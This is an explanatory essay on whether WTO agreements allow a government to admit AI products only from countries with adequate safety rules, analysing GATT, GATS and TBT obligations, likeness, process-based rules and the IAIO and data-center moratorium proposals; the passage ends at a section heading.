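# WTO Law and Import Conditions Based on Foreign AI Safety Rules

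## What would an import condition based on foreign AI safety rules look like?

An import condition is a requirement that a foreign product or service must meet before a government lets it onto the market. Most import conditions concern the product or service itself, such as a rule that toy paint contain no lead or that a car's brakes work. A government that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) strictly might go further and admit AI only from countries whose safety rules it considers adequate. Whether it may do so depends largely on World Trade Organization (WTO) law. WTO panels, the groups of experts that first hear disputes, do not appear to have ruled on such a condition for AI, so any answer has to rely on the treaties and on disputes over other products.

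### The WTO and its agreements

The WTO is an organisation of governments that oversees the rules of trade among its 166 members. They include the United States, China and the EU, and they account for over 95% of world trade, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department. The WTO treaties that matter most for AI are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement).

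GATT dates from 1947 and covers goods. The WTO's 1998 handbook *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* describes its core obligations. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a member that grants an advantage to one country's products to grant the same advantage, immediately and unconditionally, to like products from every other member. National treatment requires a member to treat imports no worse than its own like products once they have crossed the border and any customs duty has been paid. Article XI adds a general ban on quotas and prohibitions, for exports as well as imports, so that tariffs remain the ordinary means of protection. The first two obligations apply only between "like" products, meaning products that compete closely enough to require equal treatment. Lawyers could argue at length over whether a carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one are like.

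GATS extended similar principles to services when the WTO was created in 1995. It covers every service except those that governments supply on a non-commercial basis, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, and it applies whether the supplier works from abroad or sets up in the customer's country. Most-favoured-nation treatment is again a general duty, though members could list exemptions from it. National treatment is narrower than under GATT. Each member owes it only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, which records the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and any limits it attached. Two members may therefore owe different treatment to the same foreign AI company.

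The TBT Agreement covers product requirements, standards and testing, but only for goods. It lets members regulate for safety if they do not discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and it directs them to international standards where suitable ones exist.

Only governments can bring a WTO dispute, so a company shut out of a foreign market must first persuade its own government to act. That government must then show that a WTO agreement applies to the measure and that the measure breaches an obligation in it. If it succeeds, the defending government can still plead an exception, but must prove that the exception applies. Even a measure that breaches a basic duty of equal treatment can be lawful if an exception applies. The general exceptions, in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV, excuse measures that serve listed aims, such as protecting human life and health. Their opening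 clause (the chapeau) forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised protection. Separate security exceptions, in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis, excuse certain measures that a government takes to protect its essential security interests.

### Three designs

The wording of a condition affects every one of these steps. A product-based condition admits any AI product that meets a stated safety requirement, wherever the product comes from. The EU's AI Act broadly works this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that the Act keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU's internal market.

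Under a firm-based condition, the government admits AI products from any developer whose own safety practices pass an inspection, wherever the developer is based. Scholefield and colleagues recommend security and governance audits for companies that train the largest models, in which auditors check whether a company manages risk properly and has a culture of safety. An importing country that required such an audit before admitting a model would be applying a firm-based condition.

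A country-based condition admits AI products only from countries whose safety regime the importer judges adequate, whatever the individual supplier does. Governments already use this design in aviation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries comply with the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, even those with spotless records. The United States once admitted shrimp only from countries with rules to protect sea turtles, and the resulting dispute is the closest thing to a precedent for AI. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act (CSA2) that would exclude suppliers from designated countries.

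### A careful developer in the wrong country

Suppose that country A admits AI only from jurisdictions it has certified. Country B is also a WTO member, but it has no AI safety law and no certificate. A careful developer in B makes models that would pass every safety test A applies at home. This developer could sell in A under a product-based or firm-based condition, but A's country-based condition excludes it. Improving its models would not help, because only B's government can change B's laws. Meanwhile, a careless developer in a certified country keeps its access to A until its own regulator catches it.

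The developer in B wants to sell four things in A. One is an AI chip. A chip is a good, so GATT applies. But it has only a weak connection to B's lack of AI safety rules, because it is not a trained model and poses no risk of its own until somebody runs a model on it.

Another example is a medical scanner with a built-in model that reads the images. The scanner is also a good, and if A requires certain tests before sale, the TBT Agreement may apply in addition to GATT. A is concerned less with the finished scanner than with how the developer trained and tested the model inside it. Trade lawyers call this a process and production method, meaning how a product was made rather than what it is.

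The developer also sells remote access to a model that runs on servers in B. Customers in A pay to send it questions over the internet, and no good crosses the border. This fits the GATS category of cross-border supply. The International Trade Administration puts an architect in the United States who serves a client abroad in the same category. Some of A's obligations to the developer will depend on A's schedule of commitments.

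Finally, the developer offers a model's weights for download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. WTO members have never settled whether such a download counts as a good or a service. A company in a certified country, C, could download the weights and sell access to the model in A. Country A would then have to decide whether the model comes from B, where the developer trained it, or from C, where it runs.

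### Why governments might want such a condition

The case for import conditions begins with competition. Trager and colleagues argue that rivalry pushes companies to spend as little as they can on safety, and that governments may relax their rules to give their own companies an edge. A strict country then loses business to lax ones, and its developers have reason to complain or leave. An import condition reduces the advantage of leaving, because a developer that moves to B loses its customers in A.

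Strict rules at home also fail to keep foreign models out. Developers put models online, through paid access or as free downloads, and people everywhere can use them at once. Thieves can copy model files. Someone could use an AI system in one country to design a chemical or biological agent and release it in another. These dangers are reasons for international rules, but an import condition addresses them only indirectly. A criminal in B can use a model from B to attack people in A even if A has imported nothing. A ban protects customers in A from models sold to them, but it can reduce the wider danger only by putting pressure on B's government to regulate. Trager and colleagues say openly that they want the threat of exclusion from AI markets to bring countries into an agreement and keep them there. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade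 component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

Even when a developer in B is careful, A may be unable to rely only on testing that developer's models. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Some of the most demanding evaluations also require deep access to a model and security clearance, and a government institute may be able to get these only for models developed in its own country. If so, A needs a competent regulator in B that watched the model's development and whose findings A can trust.

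This argument is serious, but it is not enough to justify a country-based condition. If tests cannot certify a model from B, they cannot certify one from A either, so A must be relying on supervision of its own developers. A could offer the developer in B the same supervision, by sending inspectors or accepting a report from an accredited auditor. This would depend on B's permission and on how much the developer is willing to show foreign officials. A's motive may also be partly protectionist. If A has AI companies, they gain when it shuts out a competitor, and Trager and colleagues themselves warn that governments may put up trade barriers to protect national AI industries.

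### Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues offer the most developed country-based condition for AI. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)" for compliance. The IAIO would check whether a country had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. As one possible standard, they suggest that certified countries require a licence to develop and deploy any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. National regulators would deal with the companies, partly so that countries with leading laboratories would not have to open them to international inspectors.

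To enforce the scheme, participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest that imposing these restrictions could be made a condition of certification. This would prevent a country from joining the group while still buying from outsiders, and governments would no longer need to find the political will to punish each offender.

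Manufacturers use AI in design, quality control and much else, so a ban on importing goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains could cover products that nobody would call AI. Elsewhere in the same work, Trager and colleagues describe a narrower rule that covers only "relevant AI products", which would have a very different effect on trade. A ban on goods would not by itself cover paid remote access, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products. The scheme gives the careful developer in B only an indirect way into the market. The IAIO might monitor companies directly as a service to countries that lack the capacity, but B's government would have to want this.

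In a short legal appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that import and export controls of this kind are "prima facie" (at first sight) compatible with trade law. They concede that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI, since members have made no agreement specifically about it, but they assume that it does. They rely mainly on two exceptions. One allows governments to take measures necessary to protect life, health and safety, if they avoid unjustifiable discrimination and disguised protection. The other allows governments to act for their essential security interests. They add that these exceptions arguably cover process and production methods as well as finished products. They also regard the controls as legitimate under the TBT Agreement, for which the IAIO could supply the international standards.

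The appendix gives most attention to the necessity test, which several of the general exceptions require. Trager and colleagues write that a panel would consider how important the public interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They take the importance of the interest as given because of the risks of AI, and expect it to weigh heavily in favour of even a severe restriction. They say the measure's contribution and the alternatives to it would depend on how governments design the controls, and conclude that the controls would probably pass the test if they follow internationally agreed standards and are effective against the risks.

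Much depends on those two conditions. Country A may be acting alone, without agreed standards, and may have little evidence that its ban reduces danger. It might also be able to restrict trade less by inspecting the developer in B and testing what it sells. Trager and colleagues turn straight to the exceptions without working out which duties the controls would breach, although the nature of the breach affects what a government has to justify. Later sections test their claims in the order a panel would consider them.

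### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a pending bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, applies the country-based design to exports. Its main provision would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Another section would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware", which includes chips and computers, to any country whose own statutes or regulations are not "comparable to the laws described in section 3(b)(1)". The ban would apply only to hardware for AI data centers or for training and running AI models at scale. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents it as a way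 to stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

The laws in section 3(b)(1) go far beyond safety. They would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. They would also have to prevent job displacement, share the wealth of AI companies with the public, let local communities reject data centers, rule out subsidies for data centers, and ensure that those centers create union jobs. Few countries, if any, have comparable laws. The United States does not have them either, which is the reason for the moratorium. Yet the export ban would start on the day the bill became law, so other countries would have to match American laws that did not yet exist. The bill does not define "comparable" or set up a neutral body like the IAIO, so the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether a country's laws were comparable.

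GATT applies to the bill even though the bill concerns exports. The most-favoured-nation duty covers export rules, as Japan's trade ministry, METI, explains in its summary of Article I. Article XI forbids bans on exports as well as imports. A country that could not buy American chips would have much the same complaint as the developer in B.

The bill has made little progress. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with 14 cosponsors. In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly (2026) judged in March that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber because most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center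 moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a moratorium on data centers after the November midterm elections, and it names Sanders among his possible allies. Of the others it names, Roger Marshall supports local moratoriums, Raphael Warnock supports a statewide one in Georgia, and Richard Blumenthal has not publicly called for a total moratorium. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse.

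## Which WTO obligations would such a condition breach?

A WTO panel would have to consider the developer's four exports separately, even though Country A would see its refusal to admit them as one policy. This is because GATT gives foreign goods a fairly uniform set of rights, while the rights of foreign services depend heavily on what each importing country has promised.

### Goods or services?

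The chip and the medical scanner are plainly goods under GATT. Many such products also enter duty-free under the Information Technology Agreement, in which a group of WTO members agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors and related equipment. According to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), the group has grown to 84 members, which account for about 97% of world trade in these products, and over 50 members agreed in 2015 to abolish tariffs on another 201 products. The duty-free treatment applies to imports from every WTO member, so B benefits even if it never signed. However, the agreement removes only tariffs, so if A bans B's chips, B has to rely on GATT.

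Remote access to a model is most plausibly a computer service. Many WTO members based their schedules of commitments on a provisional UN classification from 1991. A model that takes in text and returns text fits that classification's data processing category (843) reasonably well, but less well once the developer sells it for a particular job. Chander (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, considers an app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The app processes data, but under the UN classification the most specific description takes precedence, and medical diagnosis is more specific. A country that has opened data processing but not health services has therefore probably not opened AI diagnosis. The panel in *China–Electronic Payment Services* (2012) doubted that it could always tell which description was more specific, and asked instead whether several services formed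 one integrated service. Chander thinks this leads to much the same result. The developer in B may thus have a right to sell a general chatbot in A but not to sell the same model for medical diagnosis.

Whether downloaded weights count as goods or services is disputed. WTO members have argued about this question for electronically delivered software since they adopted a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998. The WTO Secretariat reports that they have not discussed it specifically for AI.

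The argument for treating weights as goods is that customs officers would treat a disk of weights posted to A as a good, and a download gives the buyer the same file. The buyer can keep, copy and run that file without further help from the developer, whereas remote access requires the developer to keep supplying it. It would be odd if A could avoid its GATT duties merely because the developer sent the weights online instead of by post.

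The argument against applying GATT is that it is designed for things customs officers can classify, value and stop, and a download never reaches them. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the Journal of World Trade, calls a general goods classification for generative AI "legally and strategically untenable" and analyses national AI rules under GATS instead. Supporters of this view can also cite *China–Publications* (2009), in which the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, treated the electronic distribution of sound recordings as a service. That ruling covered the business of distribution and did not decide whether a downloaded file is itself a good. A panel would probably still choose GATS for weights, since it could build on the ruling. But because the article objects to a *general* goods classification, a model could still count as a good where the developer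 hands over the complete model once and for all.

If weights are goods, an import ban breaches GATT whatever A has promised about services. If they are services, B must first check what A committed to in its GATS schedule. The company in C that downloads the weights and sells access from its own servers is easier to classify. GATS identifies a cross-border service by the place from which the supplier provides it, so this company supplies a service from C, which A has certified. To exclude it, A would need a further rule about where the model was trained, and then C could complain as well as B.

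### How to read a schedule of commitments

The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) distinguishes four ways, or modes, of supplying a service. The supplier can work from abroad (mode 1), the customer can travel to the supplier (mode 2), the supplier can set up an office or subsidiary in the customer's country (mode 3), or the supplier's staff can travel there (mode 4). A schedule takes each listed sector in turn and records, mode by mode, the limits that the government has kept on market access and on national treatment. The WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China* (2001) sets out China's schedule in this form. An entry in A's schedule might look like this:

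| Sector | Limits on market access | Limits on national treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing services (843) | (1) None (2) None (3) Local partner required (4) Unbound | (1) None (2) None (3) None (4) Unbound |

"None" is the most generous entry, since it means that A keeps no limits. A has therefore promised that foreign companies may process data for customers in A from abroad, on the same terms as A's own companies. "Unbound" would have meant that A had promised nothing for that mode.

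The EU and the United States both made promises of this kind, listing computer services broadly with no limits on cross-border supply. China's list is shorter, but it includes data processing, also with no limits on cross-border supply. China could argue, however, that a chatbot belongs under online information and data processing, which its schedule places among telecommunications services. China kept much tighter limits on those services and required foreign suppliers to work through joint ventures.

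Many other countries promised less. The WTO Secretariat counts 141 schedules, counting the EU's as one. Of these, 84 contain some commitment on computer services and 53 cover the whole sector. Of the commitments on computer services, 67% place no sector-specific limit on cross-border supply. In most other sectors, a majority of members have made no commitments, which matters for models that give legal advice, teach or diagnose.

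The entry for "data processing" can cover a language model, even though the governments that wrote it were thinking of tasks such as payroll. Most of these entries date from the 1990s, and none of them mentions AI. In *China–Publications*, China argued that its promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered only physical products, not music sent over the internet. The Appellate Body disagreed, finding the words in China's schedule "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". As Chander points out, it did not think that electronic distribution had to be feasible when China joined the WTO. "Data processing" is at least as generic as "sound recording", so it can also apply to technology that governments did not foresee.

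This reasoning shows that an old entry can cover a new technology, but not which entry covers a model that can do the work of many professions. If a panel read "data processing" to include everything such a model does, a government that had deliberately kept legal or medical services closed would be treated as having opened them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana, 2022) lists the classification of AI-powered services among the factors that affect how tightly GATS binds governments, along with AI's effect on the modes of supply and on likeness.

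A can withdraw a commitment in its services schedule under GATS Article XXI, which requires three months' notice and, if affected members ask, negotiations over compensation, which can end in arbitration. But withdrawal would not make a country-based condition lawful, because most-favoured-nation treatment does not depend on the schedule. A could exclude foreign suppliers in general, but it could not exclude B's suppliers while admitting C's.

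### The duties on goods

If A's customs officers turn back the developer's chips because B has no certificate, the clearest breach is of GATT Article XI:1, which forbids import prohibitions and restrictions "other than duties, taxes or other charges". The article also covers import licences and "other measures", so calling the certificate a licensing scheme would not exempt it. B would not have to show that its chips are like those of other producers, or that the ban benefits A's chipmakers. The exceptions in Article XI:2, for such things as food shortages and farm surpluses, do not apply.

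A's best reply is that its condition is a domestic safety rule that happens to affect foreign products. A 1984 panel on Canada's Foreign Investment Review Act, quoted in the NUS Centre for International Law's *WTO Unit 6 NTBs* (2016), distinguished measures affecting the "importation" of products, which come under Article XI:1, from measures affecting "imported products", which come under Article III. Under a note to Article III, a domestic rule remains one even if customs officers enforce it at the border, provided that it also applies to like domestic products. A law that no hospital may use an untested scanner, whoever made it, would qualify. A country-based condition is harder to present as a domestic rule, since A's own manufacturers never have to prove that a foreign government has good laws. A might answer that it requires a competent regulator to have supervised every model, foreign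 or domestic, and that its own regulator is competent.

Even if a panel accepted this, A would still owe B's products national treatment under Article III:4 of *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1947), which covers all laws that affect their sale, purchase or use. In its 2001 report in *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body held that distinguishing between like products does not by itself treat imports worse. The comparison is between the whole group of like imports and the whole group of like domestic products. A product-based condition can pass this test if it allows the sale of good scanners and bars bad ones, whichever of the two countries they come from. A country-based condition excludes every scanner from B, including the good ones, while A's manufacturers keep their market.

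The most-favoured-nation duty in GATT Article I:1 covers how A treats B's scanners compared with C's. It applies to import rules and to the domestic laws covered by Article III:4, so A could not avoid it by applying its condition in hospitals instead of at the border. Under Article XIII:1, A also may not prohibit a product from B unless it similarly prohibits the like product from all other countries. A scheme that certifies some countries and excludes the rest is very unlikely to comply.

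Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1 cover exports as well as imports, so the export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would face claims under all three. Article III:4 would not apply because it protects only imports.

### Is a safely trained model like an unsafely trained one?

A could defeat the claims under Articles I, III:4 and XIII by showing that B's products are not "like" the ones it admits. This argument would not help with Article XI:1, which does not depend on likeness, so it matters most for a condition that a panel accepts as a domestic rule.

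Panels usually compare products by four criteria: physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and tariff classification. These criteria developed out of a 1970 GATT report on border taxes. The Appellate Body regards them as tools for sorting the evidence, not as a closed list. It wrote that likeness under Article III:4 is fundamentally about "the nature and extent of a competitive relationship" between the products.

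The Appellate Body applied these criteria to a French ban on asbestos. Canada, which exported chrysotile asbestos, complained that France still allowed substitute fibres made of glass, cellulose and polyvinyl alcohol. The panel found that the fibres were "like" products because manufacturers could swap them in a small number of uses, and it refused to consider the risk to health. The Appellate Body reversed this finding. Inhaled chrysotile causes cancer, and the substitutes are not carcinogenic to the same extent. The Appellate Body treated carcinogenicity as a defining physical property of chrysotile. It also thought that the danger would affect demand, since a company that puts fibres into brake linings has to consider its customers' fears and its own liability. Because the fibres differed so much physically, Canada had "a very heavy burden" to show that they really competed.

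A would want to argue that unsafe AI is analogous to asbestos. Suppose two medical scanners are identical except that one developer carefully trained and tested the model inside and the other did not. If the careless developer's model misses tumours, or fails on patients unlike those in its training data, A can point to a physical difference much like toxicity. If both models perform equally well in every available test, A can point only to a difference in how they were developed. Both scanners have the same use and tariff heading. Hospitals would probably care about the difference if they knew of it, because they treat patients and can be sued.

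The criteria help A less with a downloadable chatbot, assuming a panel treats its weights as goods. Governments worry that such a model could help somebody build a weapon, but the customer who buys it does not bear most of that risk. Many customers will not know how the developer tested for it, and some may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. The Appellate Body recognised that people react differently to danger, and gave tobacco as an example of a product that is widely used despite its well-known risks. A also could not dismiss consumers' tastes as irrelevant on the ground that its own ban has disturbed the market, because a panel may look at suppressed demand and at other countries where both models are on sale. If customers there switch freely between a safe model and a dangerous one, the two are probably like products.

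In a separate opinion quoted in the commentary *EC–Asbestos*, one Appellate Body member who heard the asbestos appeal expressed "substantial doubt" about whether a fundamentally economic reading of likeness was necessary or appropriate, but did not decide the question. A panel that shared this doubt could give more weight to danger to third parties, though it would still want evidence that the model was in fact more dangerous.

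None of this gives much support to a country-based condition, because A's rule does not separate safe models from unsafe ones. B would compare its careful developer's scanner with one from an equally careful developer in C, and the two would differ only by country. Panels have often presumed likeness where a rule distinguishes products purely by origin. B should still bring evidence that the products compete, because in *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016) the Appellate Body would not presume likeness where the distinction depended on countries' cooperation over tax information.

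### Can a government look at how a product was made?

A could also argue that models trained in different ways are different products, even if no test can tell them apart. This raises the old dispute over process and production methods.

Steve Charnovitz, whose work Chander draws on, divides such rules into three types. A "how-produced" standard concerns the production method, a "producer characteristics" standard concerns the producer, and a "government policy" standard concerns the exporting country's law. A firm-based condition for AI would combine the first two types, since an inspector would examine both the developer and its training and testing. A country-based condition is a government policy standard.

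The traditional objection is that GATT compares products, and a method that leaves no trace in the product cannot make it a different product. A GATT panel took this view in 1991, when Mexico challenged an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. The panel reasoned that Article III covers rules on tuna as a product, that fishing methods do not affect the tuna, and that the ban therefore came under Article XI. GATT's members never adopted the panel's report, so it has limited authority. But it reflects a serious worry that, if methods count, any importer can demand that other countries copy its laws on labour, farming or energy. The supply-chain ban that Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified AI could go as far as blocking a car from C because its engineers used a model from B to design the door handles, even if the car would be the same without the model.

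Defenders of such rules reply that the text of GATT contains no general ban on them. Charnovitz calls their illegality a "myth". The likeness test in *EC–Asbestos* depends on evidence about competition, and buyers sometimes care how a product is made. Some pay more for free-range eggs, for example. Even if two products are found to be like, A breaches Article III:4 only if it also treats imports less favourably.

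This reply is stronger in the case of AI. Services are often hard to judge by inspection, as Chander observes, so governments regulate the supplier's training and methods instead, which is why they license accountants and engineers. A model is also hard to judge by inspection if its dangerous abilities may not show up in tests. An inspector who knows what data the developer used, what it tested for and what it did about the failures may learn more about the model than a customer could by using it. On this view, the training record is evidence about the product, and an importing government has good reason to ask for it.

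The developer's methods shape the model's weights. A law in B would affect the model only if it changed what the developer did, and A could find that out by inspecting the developer. The case for looking at production methods is therefore not a good reason to ask about B's laws. A panel that fully accepted that case could uphold a firm-based condition under Article III:4 and still find that a country-based one breached it.

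### Does "unconditionally" forbid every condition?

Lawyers disagree about what the word "unconditionally" in Article I:1 requires of A. On a strict reading, once A has admitted C's scanners, it may not make B's meet any condition unrelated to the scanner itself. On a looser reading, A may set conditions that do not discriminate between countries.

The strict reading has some support in old cases. In the early 1950s Belgium charged a levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family allowance systems resembled its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and in 1952 a GATT panel found the scheme inconsistent with Article I because it discriminated between countries according to their social legislation. No other case resembles A's condition so closely on this point. In *Indonesia–Autos* (1998) a WTO panel went further, saying that advantages could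 not depend on criteria unrelated to the imported product. If that is right, even a firm-based condition would be hard to defend, because an audit of a developer's safety culture assesses the developer, not the scanner.

Later rulings favour the looser reading. The panel in *Canada–Autos* (2000) held that "unconditionally" rules out only conditions that discriminate by origin. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body likewise accepted that members may attach conditions, but not ones that damage the competitive opportunities of like products from some members. The EU had banned seal products, with an exception for traditional hunts by indigenous communities. The exception was formally open to any country, but nearly all of Greenland's products qualified and most of Canada's and Norway's did not, so the Appellate Body found a breach.

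The looser reading is more convincing, since the strict one would threaten much ordinary regulation. The looser reading would allow a firm-based condition if developers everywhere had a fair chance of passing. A would have to design the audit carefully, because one that only A's auditors could conduct, in A's language and at A's prices, might have the same effect as the EU's seal exception.

A's country-based condition discriminates by origin on either reading. B's developers cannot pass a law, and until their government does, all their products are excluded from A's market because they come from B. A could argue that the looser reading permits the condition because any country can earn a certificate by passing a good law, but Belgium could have made the same argument about family allowances.

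### The duties on services

For remote access, the most important obligation is the most-favoured-nation rule in GATS Article II. It applies whatever A's schedule contains, and it too uses the word "unconditionally". Members could list exemptions only when GATS took effect or when they joined the WTO, so A would now need a waiver from the other members. If A lets customers use models from C but blocks equally safe ones from B, it breaches Article II in almost every case. A could invoke Article VII, which lets it recognise licences and certificates granted in particular countries, but that article also requires A to give other members a chance to negotiate or to show that their requirements deserve recognition, and it forbids using recognition to discriminate.

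The other duties depend on A's schedule. If A's entry is the one shown above, with "None" against cross-border supply, GATS Article XVI forbids certain limits on market access, including numerical quotas on suppliers. A will argue that its condition contains no numbers. Chander answers a similar argument by saying that a ban can count as a quota of zero, as the panel in *US–Gambling* held for a ban on remote supply. That ban applied whatever the supplier's country, whereas A admits suppliers from certified countries, so a panel would have to extend the reasoning. It probably would, since A accepts zero suppliers from B and the developer can do nothing to change that. A safety test that any supplier could pass would be different, because it regulates the quality of the service and not the number of suppliers.

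The test for national treatment under GATS Article XVII is whether A's rule changes the conditions of competition in favour of A's own like services and suppliers. It does, because A's developers can sell to customers in A and B's cannot. Under a footnote to the article, governments need not compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages that come from being foreign. A might argue that having no safety regulator at home is such a disadvantage, but the disadvantage comes from A's decision to make a foreign regulator a condition of sale.

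Likeness is less settled for services than for goods. The test again starts with whether the services compete, but GATS covers like service suppliers as well as like services. This gives A a better argument for a firm-based condition than it has under GATT. A developer that refuses all inspection may not be like one that opens its records, even if customers cannot tell their chatbots apart. No ruling settles the point for AI, and the argument again depends on the supplier's conduct, not its government's.

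The condition could also breach A's commitments on services that merely use AI. Suppose that A has opened medical diagnosis to foreign clinics but requires them to use only models from certified countries. Chander argues that a commitment on a service should cover the inputs needed to supply it, since a government could otherwise defeat the commitment by restricting those inputs. A could point to a footnote to Article XVI, which exempts limits on inputs from the ban on quotas for a service's output. But the footnote covers only that ban, and the foreign clinics could still rely on national treatment if A let its own clinics use any model.

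Finally, GATS Article VI governs how A runs its scheme in the sectors it has opened. A must administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, answer a complete application within a reasonable time, and give an affected supplier a way to have decisions reviewed. A's licensing rules and technical standards breach the article if they undermine its commitments by being vague or more burdensome than necessary, and if nobody could reasonably have expected them when A made those commitments. The second condition is easy to meet for AI, as few negotiators in 1994 can have expected safety licences for language models. A product-based or firm-based condition that did not discriminate could still breach Article VI if the licensing office never explained what applicants had to do. In February 2024, more detailed rules on licensing took effect for a group of governments that now numbers 72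 and accounts for 92.5% of world services trade, according to the WTO Secretariat. Among other things, these governments undertake to publish draft rules in advance and let interested parties comment.

### Government purchasing

Governments have much more freedom over what they buy for themselves. GATT Article III:8(a) exempts from national treatment the rules on products that government agencies buy for governmental purposes, provided the agencies do not intend to resell them commercially or use them to make goods for sale. For services bought on similar terms, GATS Article XIII goes further, exempting the rules from the most-favoured-nation and market access obligations as well as national treatment. If A's tax office refuses to subscribe to a model from B, B therefore has very little basis for a complaint under GATS, even if the reasons for refusing would be unlawful in a rule for the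 general public.

This is why bans on foreign models on official devices are easier to defend. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices, but left private citizens free to use them. Such an order resembles a large customer refusing to use a supplier it distrusts, and it restricts much less trade than a general ban. Free apps are a less certain case, because an agency that forbids its staff to install one may not be making a rule about products it purchases. However, few governments would bring a WTO case over a ban on officials using a free app.

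GATT's exemption for government purchasing covers purchasing rules but not charges, so the 1952 panel refused to excuse Belgium's levy even though it applied only to goods bought by public bodies. In *Canada–Renewable Energy* (2013), the Appellate Body held that the exemption applies only when the product a government discriminates against competes with the product it buys. Ontario was buying electricity, so the exemption did not cover its requirement that generators use local equipment. By the same reasoning, A could refuse to buy scanners with models from B, but would have more trouble defending a requirement that its electricity suppliers use no chips from B. The exemption may also not cover purchases by a public hospital that sells scans commercially.

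Some governments have given up part of this freedom by joining the WTO's separate Agreement on Government Procurement. Its members, including the EU and the United States, have promised one another equal treatment when the agencies they list make purchases above certain values. China has not joined, so it could not use that agreement to challenge a ban on Chinese models in government offices.

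## When do AI safety requirements count as technical regulations, and what must they satisfy?

If A dropped its country-based condition and instead required every AI scanner to pass a safety test, it would avoid most of the GATT claims. It would still have to comply with the TBT Agreement, which applies in addition to GATT and is more demanding. Even a rule that treats all scanners equally can violate the TBT Agreement if it restricts trade more than its aim requires, fails to use a suitable international standard, or takes effect before other governments have had a chance to comment.

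### What the definition covers

Most of these duties apply only to "technical regulations". The TBT Agreement defines a technical regulation as a document that lays down product characteristics or "their related processes and production methods", and with which compliance is mandatory. The WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), a panel report on Malaysia's complaint about EU biofuel rules, divides this definition into three requirements. The document must apply to an identifiable product or group of products, lay down characteristics or related production methods, and be binding.

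Suppose A forbids the sale of any scanner whose built-in model finds fewer than 95% of the tumours in a standard set of images. This rule is a technical regulation because it is binding, applies to an identifiable group of products (scanners with built-in models), and sets a product characteristic. The detection rate is a product characteristic because the term covers any feature or quality that a regulator can define objectively.

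A rule about training is harder to classify. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body held that a rule about a production method counts as a technical regulation only if the method has a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics. If A requires developers to train their models on images from patients of all ages, the connection is close, since the training images affect which tumours the model finds. The connection is much weaker if A requires developers to protect whistleblowers, and B might then have to rely on GATT alone.

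A requirement can be "mandatory" even if products that don't meet it can still be sold. The EU limited how much palm oil fuel could count towards its renewable energy targets but did not ban its sale. There was little or no demand for fuel that did not count, and the WTO panel found the limits mandatory because they controlled access to an important part of the market. By the same reasoning, A could be applying a technical regulation if it allowed the sale of untested scanners but let public health insurance pay only for scans made with tested ones.

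The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", but an explanatory note excludes services. If the developer in B builds its model into a scanner, A's safety test must satisfy the TBT Agreement. If a hospital in A instead sends its images to the same model on a server in B, the agreement does not cover an identical test. B would have to rely on the weaker rules on domestic regulation in GATS Article VI. Sekine suggests in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that many of the EU AI Act's requirements would count as "technical standards" under that article. For downloaded weights, coverage under the TBT Agreement depends on whether they are goods.

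### Is a ban on a country's products a technical regulation?

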